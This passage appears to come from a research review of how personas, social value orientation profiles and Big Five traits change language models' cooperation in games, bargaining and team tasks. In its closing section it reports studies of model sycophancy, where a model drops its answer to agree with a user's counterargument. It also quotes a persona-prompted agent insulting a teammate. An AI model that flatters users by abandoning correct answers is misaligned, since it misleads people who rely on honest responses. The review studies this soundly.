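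| Turn | Take pays self / other | Zero-end, 8° | Zero-end, 37° | Fair-end, 8° | Fair-end, 37° |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 30 / 10 | 28% | 14% | 26% | 12% |
| 2 | 60 / 20 | 55% | 36% | 52% | 24% |
| 3 | 90 / 30 | 74% | 50% | 70% | 35% |
| 4 | 120 / 40 | 64% | 58% | 54% | 39% |
| 5 | 150 / 50 | 85% | 76% | 75% | 44% |
| 6 | 180 / 60 | 90% | 93% | 54% | 33% |

The prosocial profile makes Take less likely in eleven of the twelve decisions. The exception is the last turn of the zero-end game, where Take rises from 90 to 93 per cent. Passing there would leave both players with nothing, so a player who cares about the other has even more reason to take. The rise is small, but if the models had simply learned that prosocial people pass, Take should have become less likely there too.

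The models respond less strongly to the weight than an exact follower would. On the last turn of the fair-end game, a player doesn't need to guess what the other will do, because nobody moves afterwards. A selfish player should always take, since it gets 180 by taking and 140 by passing. With linear utility, a player should pass only if its weight on the other's payoff is above one half, which corresponds to an angle of 26.6 degrees. An exact follower would therefore always take at a low angle and never at a high one. The pooled models take 54 per cent of the time at a low angle and 33 per cent at a high one.

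Pooling the results could hide more consistent choices by individual models. If half the models always took and the other half always passed, the average would be close to 54 per cent. But half of them would then be giving up 40 points while playing a selfish person, so they wouldn't be following the weight either.

### Does a model need preferences of its own?

Saponara and colleagues also gave the models the Slider test without any profile, to measure their own orientation. The answers depended on details that should not matter. Listing the nine options in reverse order tended to lower the angle, though it raised GPT-5.4's. GPT-5.4 also went from self-interested to prosocial when the prompt asked it to predict a participant's choice instead of making its own. On average, a model's angle on the test was unrelated to how it played the centipede games by default.

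They conclude that SVO can be useful for simulating people even if models have no stable social preferences. A model only needs to map a stated preference onto a suitable choice. This is plausible, and actors do something similar. The order effects don't undermine this conclusion, because the profile supplies the preference that the model lacks.

In the zero-end game, however, only two of the eight models matched the human data better than a player who tossed a coin at every turn, even after the models had received their profiles. In the fair-end game, five did. The models' default play was close to all-or-nothing, unlike people's, so almost anything that made a model less certain could bring it nearer to the human average. A control with 56 profiles about something irrelevant, such as taste in music, would have shown how much of the improvement came from variety alone. The fitted curves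 are better evidence for the mapping than the error reductions, since variety alone would not put the angles in the right order.

GPT-5.4 Mini, GPT-5.4 Nano and the smaller Qwen also failed a comprehension test on the rules, each with less than a 23 per cent chance of answering all six questions correctly. The two GPT models nearly always missed the question about how many points one player receives when the other takes on the third turn. Yet GPT-5.4 Mini matched people best in the fair-end game and was one of the two models that beat the coin in the zero-end game. It may have understood the rest of the rules, and Saponara and colleagues kept all three models because a profile might still change their play meaningfully. But a model that gets the payoffs wrong can't be weighing them correctly, so a good match with human data is poor evidence that it is following a weight.

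The prompt gave the six choices, the angle and the band name together, so the models could have responded only to the word "prosocial". If so, they were doing much the same as the models that Phelps and Russell told to be altruistic. Testing the angle without the word, in small steps around a point where the right move changes, would show whether the models follow the angle itself.

### Weights inferred from play

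A prompt can change a model's advice without specifying any weights. Klingborg, Cimpeanu and Stewart (2026), in *Exploit or conform?*, asked three open models for advice on single-round games and told them what share of the community thought it good to cooperate. One was the Snowdrift game, in which both players benefit if either does a costly job, so each would like the other to do it. With no further guidance, the models cooperated less as community support for cooperation rose, apparently because they expected the other player to do the job. Adding that the user cared about money, being consistent and conforming to the community, without saying how much each mattered, reversed the trend. In the prisoner's dilemma, the same addition produced steady cooperation only when the model did not also have to recommend a belief to express in public. The researchers suspect that expressing the popular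 belief was an easier way to conform.

The most direct test of how much weight a persona produces is Abels, Fernández Domingos and Lenaerts (2026), in *Jointly Modeling Preferences and Imperfect Decision-Making in Large Language Models*. They wrote 24 personas with known intended weights, had Gemma 4 31B, Muse Glimmer 30B and Qwen 3.8 27B play them, and then worked backwards from the moves to the weights. Their utility formula is

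utility = *m* × [(1 − *a*) × own payoff + *a* × partner's payoff] − *e* × payoff gap + *v* × environmental benefit

Here *m*, *e* and *v* are the weights on money, equality and the environment, and *a* is the partner's share of the money weight. When *a* is one half, both players are weighted equally, as they are at an angle of 45 degrees.

The models played three social dilemmas of one to five rounds against scripted partners whose rules they knew. For each persona, a statistical procedure estimated the weights that made the observed moves most probable. It also allowed for random slips, short-sighted planning and a habit of repeating moves, so that a careless move would not automatically count as selfish.

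The inferred weights were close to the intended ones at the extremes. When the intended share for the partner was 0, the inferred share averaged 0.05, and when it was 1, the inferred share averaged 0.93. Intermediate weights were less accurate. Personas with intended money weights of one third and one half had almost the same inferred weights, 0.47 and 0.48. A persona meant to care only about the environment, with an intended weight of 1, had an inferred weight of 0.99 in one game and 0.42 in another. Abels and colleagues acknowledge that some of these gaps may come from the statistical model instead of the language models. But the inferred weights predicted new moves better than the intended ones did, which suggests that at least part of the difference comes from how the language models played.

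Without a persona, all three models valued their partner's payoff about as much as their own on 15 choice tests, including SVO-type splits, but gave it almost no weight in the games. Their near-selfish play was consistent across three different games, which complicates the idea that models have no stable preferences.

Each persona in this study had only one wording, which used plain phrases such as "giving equal consideration to each" and no numbers. A model told to count each of its partner's points as 40 per cent of one of its own might do better, at least if it could write out the sums before moving.

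## Which Big Five traits change how much a model cooperates?

Agreeableness changes a model's cooperation most. Neuroticism seems to lower cooperation in some settings, and the effects of the other three traits are weak or inconsistent. Agreeableness is also the best predictor of cooperation in people, but the link is much weaker, so a model with an agreeable or disagreeable persona can exaggerate how such a person would behave.

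### The same traits in people

Thielmann, Spadaro and Balliet (2020), in *Personality and Prosocial Behavior*, combined 770 studies of how people's personality traits relate to their play in six games, including the dictator game, the prisoner's dilemma and the public goods game. Across all the games, agreeableness correlated at 0.12 with generous or cooperative play, and openness at 0.07. Conscientiousness, extraversion and neuroticism correlated at about zero. Kline, Bankert and colleagues (2019), in *Personality and prosocial behavior*, had also linked agreeableness and openness, but not the other three traits, to such play, using 15 experiments with nearly 2,500 observations.

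The correlation for agreeableness was highest in the dictator game, at 0.16, and only 0.07 in social dilemmas. Suppose half of all players were agreeable, the other half were disagreeable, and half of all players cooperated. A correlation of 0.07 would then mean that 53.5 per cent of the agreeable players cooperated, compared with 46.5 per cent of the disagreeable ones.

The effect may also wear off in repeated games. Kagel and McGee (2014), in *Personality and cooperation in finitely repeated prisoner's dilemma games*, found that agreeable people were more likely to cooperate early on. Eugenio Proto and co-authors found that agreeableness and conscientiousness raised cooperation only temporarily, while intelligence had a large and lasting effect. Perhaps temperament influences people's opening moves, and the other player's behavior matters more after that.

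In *It pays to pay* (Loennqvist, Verkasalo and Walkowitz, 2010), 60 people played a prisoner's dilemma for real money and another 60 played it hypothetically. Personality predicted decisions only when the money was real, with lower neuroticism and higher openness going with more cooperation. Neuroticism had its effect through people's attitudes to risk. Agreeableness did not significantly predict cooperation, but with 60 people only a correlation of about 0.25 or more would have been statistically significant, so the experiment would probably have missed an effect of the usual size.

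Personality predicted nothing in the condition closest to how language models play, which is for invented points. There is little reason to expect the same result in models, because a model's persona is an instruction rather than a temperament.

### Three models fill in a questionnaire

Sakai and colleagues ran three experiments on GPT-3.5-turbo, GPT-4o and GPT-5. They first gave each model the Big Five Inventory 20 times. The table shows the average scores, on a scale of 1 to 5, beside human averages from a 2003 study by Srivastava and colleagues.

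| Trait | GPT-3.5-turbo | GPT-4o | GPT-5 | People |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Openness | 4.58 | 4.68 | 4.69 | 3.98 |
| Conscientiousness | 4.06 | 4.12 | 4.69 | 3.55 |
| Extraversion | 3.78 | 3.15 | 3.10 | 3.18 |
| Agreeableness | 4.24 | 4.27 | 4.27 | 3.66 |
| Neuroticism | 1.96 | 1.98 | 2.11 | 3.04 |

Going by their answers, all three models are more open, conscientious and agreeable than the average person, and much calmer. Sakai and colleagues suggest that the training data favours socially desirable answers.

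They also read the scores as evidence of a stable personality, because a model's 20 results varied much less (standard deviations of 0.11 to 0.39) than people's do (0.66 to 0.90). These figures aren't comparable, because the human one measures how much people differ from one another, while the models' one measures how much a single model's answers change when it retakes the test. A fairer comparison would be one person taking the test 20 times.

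### Playing with its own scores

In the second experiment, each model played ten-round games against the five fixed opponents, both at baseline and with a profile built from its own average scores.

Giving a model its own scores in effect gave it a fairly kind persona, which the experiment compared with no persona. The prompt turned an agreeableness score of 4.27 into the sentence "You are generally cooperative and trusting, prioritizing harmony and others' well-being", and told the model to make choices that felt authentic to its profile.

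Cooperation stayed about the same or rose in all three models. GPT-3.5-turbo already cooperated a good deal with the constant defector and the random player at baseline. With the profile, it cooperated with them substantially more, and its payoff fell slightly. GPT-4o cooperated less with these two opponents at baseline, but the profile also raised its cooperation and lowered its payoff.

GPT-5 responded differently. At baseline, it often cooperated with friendly opponents until the last round and then defected, which earns slightly more than cooperating throughout. With the profile, its cooperation rate approached 100 per cent against tit-for-tat, grim trigger and the constant cooperator, so it gave up most of those extra points. Its cooperation with the constant defector hardly changed. Cooperating in the last round has no strategic value, so this change is the clearest sign in the study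 that a profile made a model kinder and not just more patient.

Sakai and colleagues link GPT-5's last-round defections to earlier evidence that models that reason before answering are more self-interested. But they ran GPT-5 at minimal reasoning effort, the setting that keeps its reasoning shortest. With more reasoning, GPT-5 might have defected in the last round even with the kind profile.

### One trait at a time

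The third experiment moved one trait at a time to 1 or 5, for a total of ten profiles per model.

Agreeableness had the largest effect in every model. Setting it to 1 reduced the cooperation rates of GPT-4o and GPT-5 to 0 per cent against all five opponents. GPT-3.5-turbo also cooperated less with every opponent than under the other profiles. The other traits had little effect, with the main exception that GPT-3.5-turbo with an introverted profile cooperated slightly less with the constant defector and the random player.

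The cooperation rate of zero is strange because the persona "strongly" puts its own interests first and the prompt also told the model to get as many points as possible. Constant defection is a poor way to earn points against tit-for-tat or grim trigger. The same description calls the player "confrontational", and GPT-4o and GPT-5 seem to have followed that part even though it worked against the player's self-interest.

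Raising agreeableness to 5 changed play much less than lowering it to 1, partly because the models started near the top of the scale. Moving from 4.27 to 5 changes "generally cooperative" to "highly cooperative" in the prompt, whereas moving to 1 replaces a cooperative character with an antagonistic one. Cooperation with the friendly opponents also had almost no room to rise. *When Does Personality Composition Matter for Multi-Agent LLM Teams?* reports a similar imbalance in teams of models that work together. Disagreeable adjectives strongly affected how the team members communicated and agreeable ones had little effect, which the paper attributes to training that already makes models cooperative.

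The other traits also varied across the full range from 1 to 5, so a narrow range of settings does not explain their weak effects. But their descriptions have less to do with the game. A conscientious player is "organized and disciplined", for instance, while the description of agreeableness includes the word "cooperative".

### What agreeableness costs

A model earns 1 point less each time it cooperates with the constant defector instead of defecting, and an average of 1.5 points less each time it cooperates with the random player. GPT-4o with agreeableness at 5 cooperated more with both opponents, and earned less on average, than under any other profile, including the one that never cooperated.

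That ranking depends heavily on the opponents. The table shows the total points that three simple strategies would earn against Sakai and colleagues' five opponents, and against the same group without the constant cooperator.

| Strategy | All five opponents | Without the constant cooperator |
|---|---|---|
| Always cooperate | 105 | 75 |
| Always defect | 118 | 68 |
| Tit-for-tat | About 121 | About 91 |

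Constant defection beats constant cooperation only because it can exploit one of the five opponents for 50 points. Tit-for-tat, which cooperates selectively, does best in both groups.

When GPT-4o received its own profile, its cooperation rose more with the random player than with the constant defector. Sakai and colleagues take this as a sign that it distinguished between opponents who only defect and opponents who might reciprocate. But the random player can't reciprocate, because its moves don't depend on what the model does, and cooperating with it gives up more payoff than cooperating with the defector. A model that sees only the moves could reasonably take some time to find this out, so GPT-4o's optimism may have been sensible, even though it lowered its payoff.

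Setting agreeableness to 5 raised GPT-5's cooperation with the constant defector and the random player less than it raised GPT-4o's. Sakai and colleagues conclude that newer models can take on a kind persona and still hold back with opponents who exploit them. The consistent trend from GPT-3.5-turbo through GPT-4o to GPT-5 supports this, but it covers only three models, all from OpenAI, and GPT-5 ran with different settings from the other two. All the profiles also shared one layout, and layout made a considerable difference for some of the models that Ye and colleagues tested.

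Tests against fixed opponents also miss a possible benefit of agreeableness, that other players may like it. In *Words or Deeds?*, Zhang, Ma and colleagues (2026) analysed games between 42 people and five GPT-4o agents, each told to be extremely high in one Big Five trait. The players could talk before each of the six rounds. People cooperated with the agreeable agent in 70.6 per cent of rounds and with the extraverted one in 54.5 per cent. Mutual cooperation gave each player 2 points and a lone cooperator got nothing, so an agent that always cooperated would score about 2 points more over six rounds at the higher rate.

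### A test on Gemini

In *How memory can affect collective and cooperative behaviors*, Hishiki, Arita and Suzuki (2026) used Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash to simulate a hundred agents, which moved around a two-dimensional space for 500 steps and played the prisoner's dilemma with whoever was nearby. At each step, an agent chose where to move and whether to cooperate or defect with all its neighbours. Points counted for more between agents who were closer together.

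Each agent had five trait scores between 0 and 1, drawn at random around an average of 0.5. The prompt gave the scores as numbers, with no explanation except that 0 was low, 0.5 was typical of a human and 1 was high. Agreeableness again had the strongest influence on cooperation, with a correlation of 0.55 when agents could see their last encounter with each neighbour. Extraversion mostly affected how far the agents moved.

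This result strengthens Sakai and colleagues' finding because it comes from another company's model and doesn't depend on extreme settings, since about two-thirds of the scores were between 0.34 and 0.66. The correlation is also far higher than the 0.07 that Thielmann and colleagues found for people in social dilemmas. However, the agents influenced one another, so an agreeable agent could have cooperated more partly because it had gathered cooperative neighbours.

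Hishiki and colleagues also ran the game with no personality scores in the prompt. When agents remembered one encounter, the cooperation rate was 83 per cent without assigned traits, compared with 26 per cent with them. They suggest that distrust starts with agents low in agreeableness or high in neuroticism and then spreads.

A simpler explanation could also be that giving Gemini an average human personality makes it less agreeable than it was without one. An agreeableness score of 0.5 may be typical of people, but it is probably low for a model. GPT-4o and GPT-5 scored 4.27, which would be about 0.82 on this scale, and Gemini may be similar. A run with every agent set to exactly 0.5 on every trait would help separate the two explanations.

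### Conflicting results for the other traits

In the Gemini study, neuroticism correlated negatively with cooperation (−0.23). Fear of exploitation may explain this. In one example from the paper, an agent with a high neuroticism score meets a defector, writes that it is "anxious about being exploited", then moves away and defects.

The games that Zhang and colleagues analysed gave a similar result. The highly neurotic GPT-4o agent cooperated least, in 67.5 per cent of rounds. The average for all five agents was 77.7 per cent, so the other four must have averaged about 80 per cent. The agents had human partners, though, and an agent may cooperate less because its partner does. No agent lacked a persona or had a low trait score, so the games also can't show whether neuroticism lowered cooperation or the other four traits raised it.

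Sakai and colleagues found hardly any effect of neuroticism in the same model, GPT-4o. The opponents may account for the difference, since a worried character has more to react to in a conversation with a person than in a list of a script's past moves. The agents in the conversational games also had instructions to show their trait in both their dialogue and their decisions.

Results were more mixed for the small open models in *How Personas Can Influence Agents to Play Split or Steal*. Personas with high neuroticism, such as an anxious researcher and a shy student, cooperated in most rounds, though they stole somewhat more than the trusting and dutiful characters. The study's high-openness group, the "Analytical" pair, stole most often from a cooperating partner, whereas in people openness goes with slightly more cooperation.

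But these life stories combine several traits at once. Three of the five highly cooperative "Prosocial" characters were also rated high in openness, so openness alone cannot explain why the Analytical pair stole. Conscientiousness is also hard to isolate, because two of the three dutiful "Principled" characters were highly agreeable too. Sakai and colleagues changed conscientiousness on its own and saw little effect, but they cite a 2025 study by Ong and colleagues in which raising it by activation steering increased cooperation.

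### A trait outside the Big Five

In *Interpolative Decoding*, Yeh, Cadigan and colleagues (2025) used the dictator game, in which the player divides $100 between itself and a coworker. They used traits from HEXACO, a personality model with six dimensions. The one it adds to the Big Five, honesty-humility, covers sincerity, fairness, modesty and freedom from greed.

The researchers wrote two prompts, one for each extreme of a trait, so that they could test points along it without writing a new persona for each one. At every token, their program combines the model's probabilities under the two prompts. With a weighted average, the result tended to jump from one extreme to the other. They got a more gradual change from a formula that amplifies the difference between the two sets of probabilities, so they used that instead.

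Giving rose with agreeableness, and more strongly with honesty-humility. Thielmann and colleagues found the same order in people playing the dictator game, with correlations of 0.11 for HEXACO agreeableness and 0.26 for honesty-humility. Across all six games, honesty-humility correlated with generous or cooperative play at 0.20, more strongly than any Big Five trait did.

HEXACO agreeableness is mainly about patience and forgiveness, so a HEXACO profile can describe someone who is slow to anger but greedy. In Sakai and colleagues' prompts, a single agreeableness score determines whether a player is trusting, confrontational or self-interested, so it is impossible to tell which of these qualities changed the model's play.

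## Is it the trait or the wording of the prompt that changes behaviour?

Both the trait and the wording seem to matter, and no one has clearly separated their effects. When researchers replaced harsh adjectives with neutral wording, more than half of the effect on bargaining remained, but only about a quarter of the effect on GPT-4o's research work. These figures are hard to interpret because the neutral wording may describe a different trait than the harsh adjectives did.

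### The circularity objection

A prompt for low agreeableness often nearly tells the model which move to make. Sakai and colleagues wrote 25 descriptions for their profiles, five for each trait. All five agreeableness descriptions mention cooperation, self-interest or both, and none of the other 20 mentions either. Agreeableness would therefore have had the largest effect in their games even if the models were only following the wording.

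The adjective lists also come close to naming the behaviour being tested. Most of them come from the psychologist Lewis Goldberg's markers of the Big Five. *LMLPA* (2024) uses a version that describes a disagreeable person with ten words, including "uncooperative", "selfish", "stingy" and "unfair". Telling a model it is "stingy" is practically telling it to give little in the dictator game, so a model that then gives little may only be following instructions.

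Trait and behaviour overlap in human research too, since the Big Five Inventory asks people whether they like to cooperate. But people who answer it are describing themselves, whereas a model given the same words in a prompt is being told to act on them. The weak link between agreeableness and cooperation in people shows that they often don't act as they describe themselves.

On one view, a persona consists only of words, so there is no trait behind the wording. *Personality pairing improves human-AI collaboration* (2025) takes roughly this view, using "personality" as shorthand for behavioural tendencies that a prompt induces. This is enough for someone who just wants a tougher negotiator, but it doesn't support the claim that agreeableness, and not just the word "uncooperative", changes how models cooperate. If the trait matters, a description of it should still change how they cooperate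 when it doesn't name the behaviour that researchers measure.

### Harsh and neutral wording

Keluskar, Bhattacharjee and Liu (2026) tested the wording most directly, in *When Does Personality Composition Matter for Multi-Agent LLM Teams?* They gave personas to Claude Sonnet 4, GPT-4o, Grok-3 and DeepSeek V3.1 in three tasks. Three agents developed a computer game in the coding task, five agents discussed a topic and proposed a research idea in the research task, and a buyer and a seller haggled over a consumer product in the bargaining task. All the agents in a team had the same persona, except in a small pilot with one disagreeable team member.

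A language model scored the coding and research by how many milestones each team reached. For bargaining, the main outcome was the share of negotiations that ended in a deal.

The low-agreeableness persona put "very" in front of seven adjectives: unkind, uncooperative, selfish, distrustful, cold, harsh and unsympathetic. The high-agreeableness persona used their opposites. To test how much the harsh wording mattered, Keluskar and colleagues also wrote a neutral paraphrase, which described the agent as "direct, candid, independent-minded, skeptical of consensus" and as preferring efficiency to diplomacy.

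| Model | Deals at baseline | Deals with harsh adjectives | Deals with neutral wording | Share of the drop that remains |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 37% | 1% | 16% | 58% |
| DeepSeek V3.1 | 18% | 0% | 7% | 61% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 31% | 0% | 10% | 68% |

The last column shows the drop with neutral wording as a share of the drop with harsh adjectives. For GPT-4o, that is 21 points out of 36. The paper gives two baselines for Claude, 31 per cent in its detailed bargaining results and 40 per cent in its comparison of the three tasks. With the higher baseline, Claude's share would be 75 per cent. Grok-3 has no share because it reached no deals under any condition.

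These shares are imprecise because each rate comes from only 100 negotiations. GPT-4o's 21-point drop, for example, could plausibly be anywhere from about 9 to 33 points. The harsh adjectives also pushed the rates to roughly zero, where they could not fall further. The neutral wording cut the odds of a GPT-4o deal by a factor of about three and the harsh adjectives cut them by a factor of nearly 60, although the second figure depends on a single deal. A safer conclusion is that neutral wording reduced deals in all three models and harsh adjectives reduced them more.

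The research scores differ much more between models. GPT-4o's score fell from 10.47 milestones to 3.53 with the harsh adjectives, but only to 8.90 with the neutral wording, so 23 per cent of the drop remained. Grok-3's score fell from 17.00 to 11.83 with the harsh adjectives and to 12.40 with the neutral wording, and DeepSeek's fell from 9.75 to 5.82 and 6.10 respectively, so about 90 per cent of the drop remained in both models. Claude's score did not fall with either wording.

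Keluskar and colleagues conclude that the harsh adjectives amplify the effect but are not its only cause, and that the rest depends on the model. This seems to describe the scores accurately. The wording appears to explain most of the research effect in GPT-4o but hardly matters in Grok-3, so testing only one of these models would have been misleading.

### Are the agents just refusing to make a deal?

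Almost no negotiations ended in a deal when the prompt used the harsh adjectives. The models may have treated "very uncooperative" as an instruction never to accept an offer. To check this, Keluskar and colleagues ran a control in which they told agents to keep making proposals but never finalise one, and measured how often agents moved away from their opening offer.

GPT-4o revised its opening offer in 95 per cent of negotiations at baseline, 90 per cent with the harsh persona and only 63 per cent with the control, a never-accept instruction. DeepSeek showed the opposite pattern, falling from 88 per cent at baseline to 47 per cent with the harsh persona but only to 87 per cent with the control. Grok-3 was similar to DeepSeek. Claude revised its opening offer in 36 per cent of negotiations with the harsh persona, but with the control it ended every negotiation on the first turn.

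The harsh persona therefore doesn't have the same effect as a ban on accepting offers. GPT-4o kept haggling and then declined to close the deal. But the control doesn't rule out that the models are just following instructions, because "uncooperative" and "selfish" are also instructions, though vaguer, and we would expect a vague instruction to produce different behaviour from an exact one. Another useful control would be to tell agents to hold out for the best price they can get, without mentioning personality.

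### Is the neutral persona still disagreeable?

Besides softening the tone, the neutral paraphrase no longer says that the agent is selfish, distrustful or uncooperative, qualities that are a large part of what psychologists mean by low agreeableness. It also drops "very" and describes the agent as "candid", which may make the agent more agreeable in one respect, since Serapio-García and colleagues list "honest" as a marker of high agreeableness. The neutral text's weaker effect could mean that the harsh words had exaggerated the trait's influence, or that the new text describes a milder or different trait.

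"Skeptical of consensus" is close to telling a negotiator not to agree, so part of the remaining drop in deals could also come from the model following an instruction. The 58 per cent for GPT-4o therefore can't be read as the trait's share of the effect.

Prompt wording can differ in how unpleasant it is and in how directly it names the behaviour. "Cold" is unpleasant but doesn't indicate whether to accept an offer of $30, while "prioritizing self-interest" is fairly neutral in tone but gives considerable guidance on how to divide money. The paraphrase mainly tested the effect of unpleasantness.

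Unpleasant words alone are probably not enough to make models argue. Keluskar and colleagues also gave coding teams adjectives for low conscientiousness and low openness. Goldberg's words for low conscientiousness, such as "irresponsible" and "lazy", are also unpleasant, but neither trait produced the argumentative conversations that low agreeableness did. It seems to matter that words for low agreeableness, such as "unkind", describe how to treat other people.

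Psychologists have a more careful way to make wording neutral. In *Social desirability in personality inventories* (2013), Bäckström and Björklund had students follow written instructions to rewrite questionnaire items without their evaluative content. People's wish to look good affected the new items less, and the questionnaire essentially kept its five-trait structure and reliability. In *The Properties and Utility of Less Evaluative Personality Scales* (2020), they found further evidence that such items measure the intended traits.

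Researchers could do the same with personas, by writing several neutral versions and checking that people still recognise each as a disagreeable character before using it in a game. But this would only remove the unpleasant tone. A description such as "puts their own interests first" could pass as neutral and still work as an instruction about how to play.

### Personas that leave out the behaviour

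Another approach is to remove words that name the behaviour from the prompt. In *The Story Shapes the Agent*, Wang, Lester and Srivastava (2026) gave GPT-4o agents a disease outbreak, a computer fault and a theft to investigate. All three investigations offered the same kinds of action, such as reading documents, talking to characters and running tests. One persona preferred learning through "conversation" and "discussion", and a rewritten version replaced these words with abstract phrases such as "dialogic sense-making".

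Wang and colleagues used the average correlation between stories to measure whether a persona changed the agents' behaviour in the same way in each one. Removing the action words from the first persona reduced this correlation from 0.22 to 0.01 (95 per cent), and removing them from a second reduced it from 0.86 to 0.37 (57 per cent).

This supports the circularity objection, with some reservations. The first persona was not very consistent to begin with, and its new version was harder to understand as well as less concrete. Agents with the abstract text still talked a little more than average in all three stories. The score measures whether a persona's effect carries over to another task, so a persona with a low score may still have had an effect within each task.

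*Consistent but Biased* (Bai, Zhang and Wang, 2026) compared rules and traits more directly. It simulated a surgery department in which seven agents discussed 20 published cases of a spinal disease. Every run used the same case reports and risk assessments, and only the prompts for the deputy and the chair, who made the final decision, changed. One version of each persona gave rules of conduct, such as deciding quickly or seeking more evidence. The other described only a temperament, without mentioning treatment, tests, the patient's family or how to run the meeting.

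| Chair's persona | "Operate now" with rules | "Operate now" with traits only |
|---|---|---|
| Autocratic | 93% | 78% |
| Avoidant | 2% | 15% |

The chair, run by DeepSeek V4 Pro, chose to operate now in 57 per cent of runs when it had no persona. Measured against that baseline, the trait descriptions kept 57 per cent of the autocratic effect and 76 per cent of the avoidant effect. This is the best evidence here that a description of character can change decisions without naming those decisions, although the deputy's prompt also changed and may have contributed.

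Some behaviour appeared only when the prompt included rules. The trait-only autocrat was described as "inclined to stop weighing further evidence", but it left no more warning signs unaddressed than a chair with no persona. The trait-only avoidant chair was described as someone who likes to spread responsibility, but it rarely passed the decision to the family. Bai and colleagues suggest that safety training may suppress conduct that breaks clinical norms unless the prompt explicitly calls for it.

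The closest equivalent for games is Phelps and Russell's study, in which character sketches changed GPT-3.5's play even though the options had neutral names. But some of the sketches, such as the fiercely competitive athlete, were not subtle.

*NetworkGames* (2025) is evidence that the exact wording of a persona need not matter much. Its agents played with personas based on the 16 Myers-Briggs personality types. The pattern of cooperation between types stayed very similar when the descriptions were replaced with ones based on the Myers-Briggs publisher's official texts. However, both sets of descriptions could still have implied how cooperative the models should be.

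### Why low agreeableness usually has more effect than high

In Keluskar and colleagues' coding teams, 56 per cent of GPT-4o's classified remarks at baseline acknowledged a teammate's contribution. The high-agreeableness persona raised this to 58 per cent, and the low-agreeableness persona cut it to 7 per cent. This fits their view that training has already made models cooperative, so a kind persona adds little while a harsh one works against the training.

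Questionnaire scores also suggest that GPT-4o's agreeableness has about eight times as much room to fall as to rise. When Serapio-García and colleagues asked the model for the extremes of agreeableness, its typical score was 1.07 at the lowest level and 4.66 at the highest. Its self-rating in the study by Sakai and colleagues was 4.27, although the two studies used different questionnaires.

In bargaining, however, the high-agreeableness persona raised GPT-4o's deal rate from 37 to 71 per cent and Claude's from 31 to 60 per cent. DeepSeek's rose from 18 to 26 per cent, which could be chance. In one passage, the paper reports that high agreeableness significantly affected outcomes only in GPT-4o's bargaining, but Claude's increase is nearly as large and would be hard to explain as chance even from the higher baseline of 40 per cent.

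This is probably because most baseline negotiations failed, leaving plenty of room for more deals. The buyer and seller had opposing goals, which may have offset some of the models' usual friendliness. The two personas had effects of almost equal size on GPT-4o, with a rise of 34 percentage points and a fall of 36. How much a kind persona can add therefore depends on how cooperative the model already is in that task, as well as on how agreeable it seems in general.

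### Why the effect did not show in the code

The harsh persona changed the coding teams' conversations drastically. One Claude agent called its teammate an "incompetent fool" and the existing file worthless. Yet Claude's teams reached 12.4 milestones on average, compared with 12.1 at baseline.

Keluskar and colleagues explain this by what each task produces. Coding agents write and revise a shared file through structured actions, and the file has to follow the rules of a programming language however rudely the agents speak to one another. In the research task, the discussion itself produces the result, so if agents don't build on one another's proposals, the proposals never combine into one idea. Structured actions don't help in bargaining, because a deal still requires one side to accept, which a disagreeable agent is reluctant to do.

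The explanation is plausible, but the contrast is clear only in GPT-4o, whose milestones fell by 13 per cent in coding and 66 per cent in research. Grok-3's fell by 24 per cent in coding and 30 per cent in research, and Claude's did not fall in either task. DeepSeek's fell by 18 or 27 per cent in coding, depending on which of the paper's two coding baselines is used, and by 40 per cent in research.

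The coding experiment also had only five tasks. GPT-4o's drop in coding was not statistically significant, but the margin of error was wide enough to include an effect as large as the one in research. A separate check found no drop in code quality, but GPT-4o's code already averaged 1 out of 5 at baseline, the lowest possible score, so its score could not fall.

The tone of the conversations did not reliably predict the results. With the harsh persona, 43 per cent of Claude's coding messages contained hostile language, but its teams lost no milestones in coding or research. GPT-4o's coding agents used no hostile language, but its research teams lost the largest share of their milestones.

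## Why can a model describe a personality that it does not act on?

A persona and a personality questionnaire both describe character in words, so a model can match one to the other without working out how such a character would act. Current models do this easily. The same persona may change a model's behavior a great deal, as in many of the games, or hardly at all.

### Self-ratings and behaviour in 12 models

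In *The Personality Illusion*, Han, Kocielnik and colleagues (2025) gave 12 chat models two questionnaires and a set of behavioural tasks. The questionnaires were the Big Five Inventory and one on self-regulation, which means controlling impulses and sticking to goals. Six models were small, with 1.5 to 8 billion parameters. The other six were Claude 3.7 Sonnet, GPT-4o, two large Llama models and two large Qwen models.

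The researchers also gave the questionnaires to the small models' base versions, which are text predictors that have not yet been trained as assistants. After this training, the models rated themselves as more open, more agreeable and less neurotic, and most of their ratings varied less from run to run. A chat model therefore describes its own personality fairly consistently. The tasks, adapted from psychology experiments, tested whether its behavior matches that description.

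| What the task measures | What the model does |
|---|---|
| Risk-taking | Chooses how many of 32 face-down cards to turn over. Good cards add points, while a bad card costs points and ends the game. |
| Social bias | Assigns words such as "peace" and "violence" to one of two social groups. |
| Honesty | Answers a factual question and rates its confidence, then rates its confidence in the same answer again. |
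| Sycophancy (going along with a user's opinion) | Answers yes or no to a moral dilemma, then answers again after a user argues for the opposite choice. |

Han and colleagues used research on people to predict the direction of the link between each trait and behaviour on each task. Agreeable people, for instance, tend to be more sycophantic. About 24 per cent of the links between the models' self-ratings and their behaviour were statistically significant, and 52 per cent of those were in the predicted direction, compared with the 50 per cent expected by chance.

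The largest models did better. Counting all links, significant or not, 64 per cent had the same direction as in people for Claude 3.7 Sonnet, 68 per cent for GPT-4o and 82 per cent for Qwen3 235B, although only the Qwen figure was clearly above chance. Higher self-rated agreeableness went with more sycophancy among the large models, as it does in people, but with less among the small ones. Both links were significant, but they nearly cancelled out in the pooled data.

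These links rely on existing differences between models and between runs. A persona provides a stronger test because researchers use it to change the self-rating deliberately. Han and colleagues compared short personas, such as "You are a character who is agreeable, supportive, compassionate", with default prompts such as "You are a helpful assistant". They then estimated how well a model's scores predicted whether the prompt contained the persona. A rise of one standard deviation in self-rated agreeableness multiplied the odds that the persona was present by about 52 (coefficient 3.95, p < 0.001), while the same rise in sycophancy multiplied them by 1.03 (coefficient 0.03, p = 0.67).

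But the sycophancy result varied across three phrasings of the persona. The coefficient ranged from −0.05 to 0.32, and at least one of the three results was highly significant, so the agreeable persona may have made models slightly more sycophantic with some phrasings. A second persona, with words such as "disciplined, persistent, goal-oriented", raised the models' ratings of their own self-regulation but had no significant effect on how many cards they turned over.

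### Faking a dark personality

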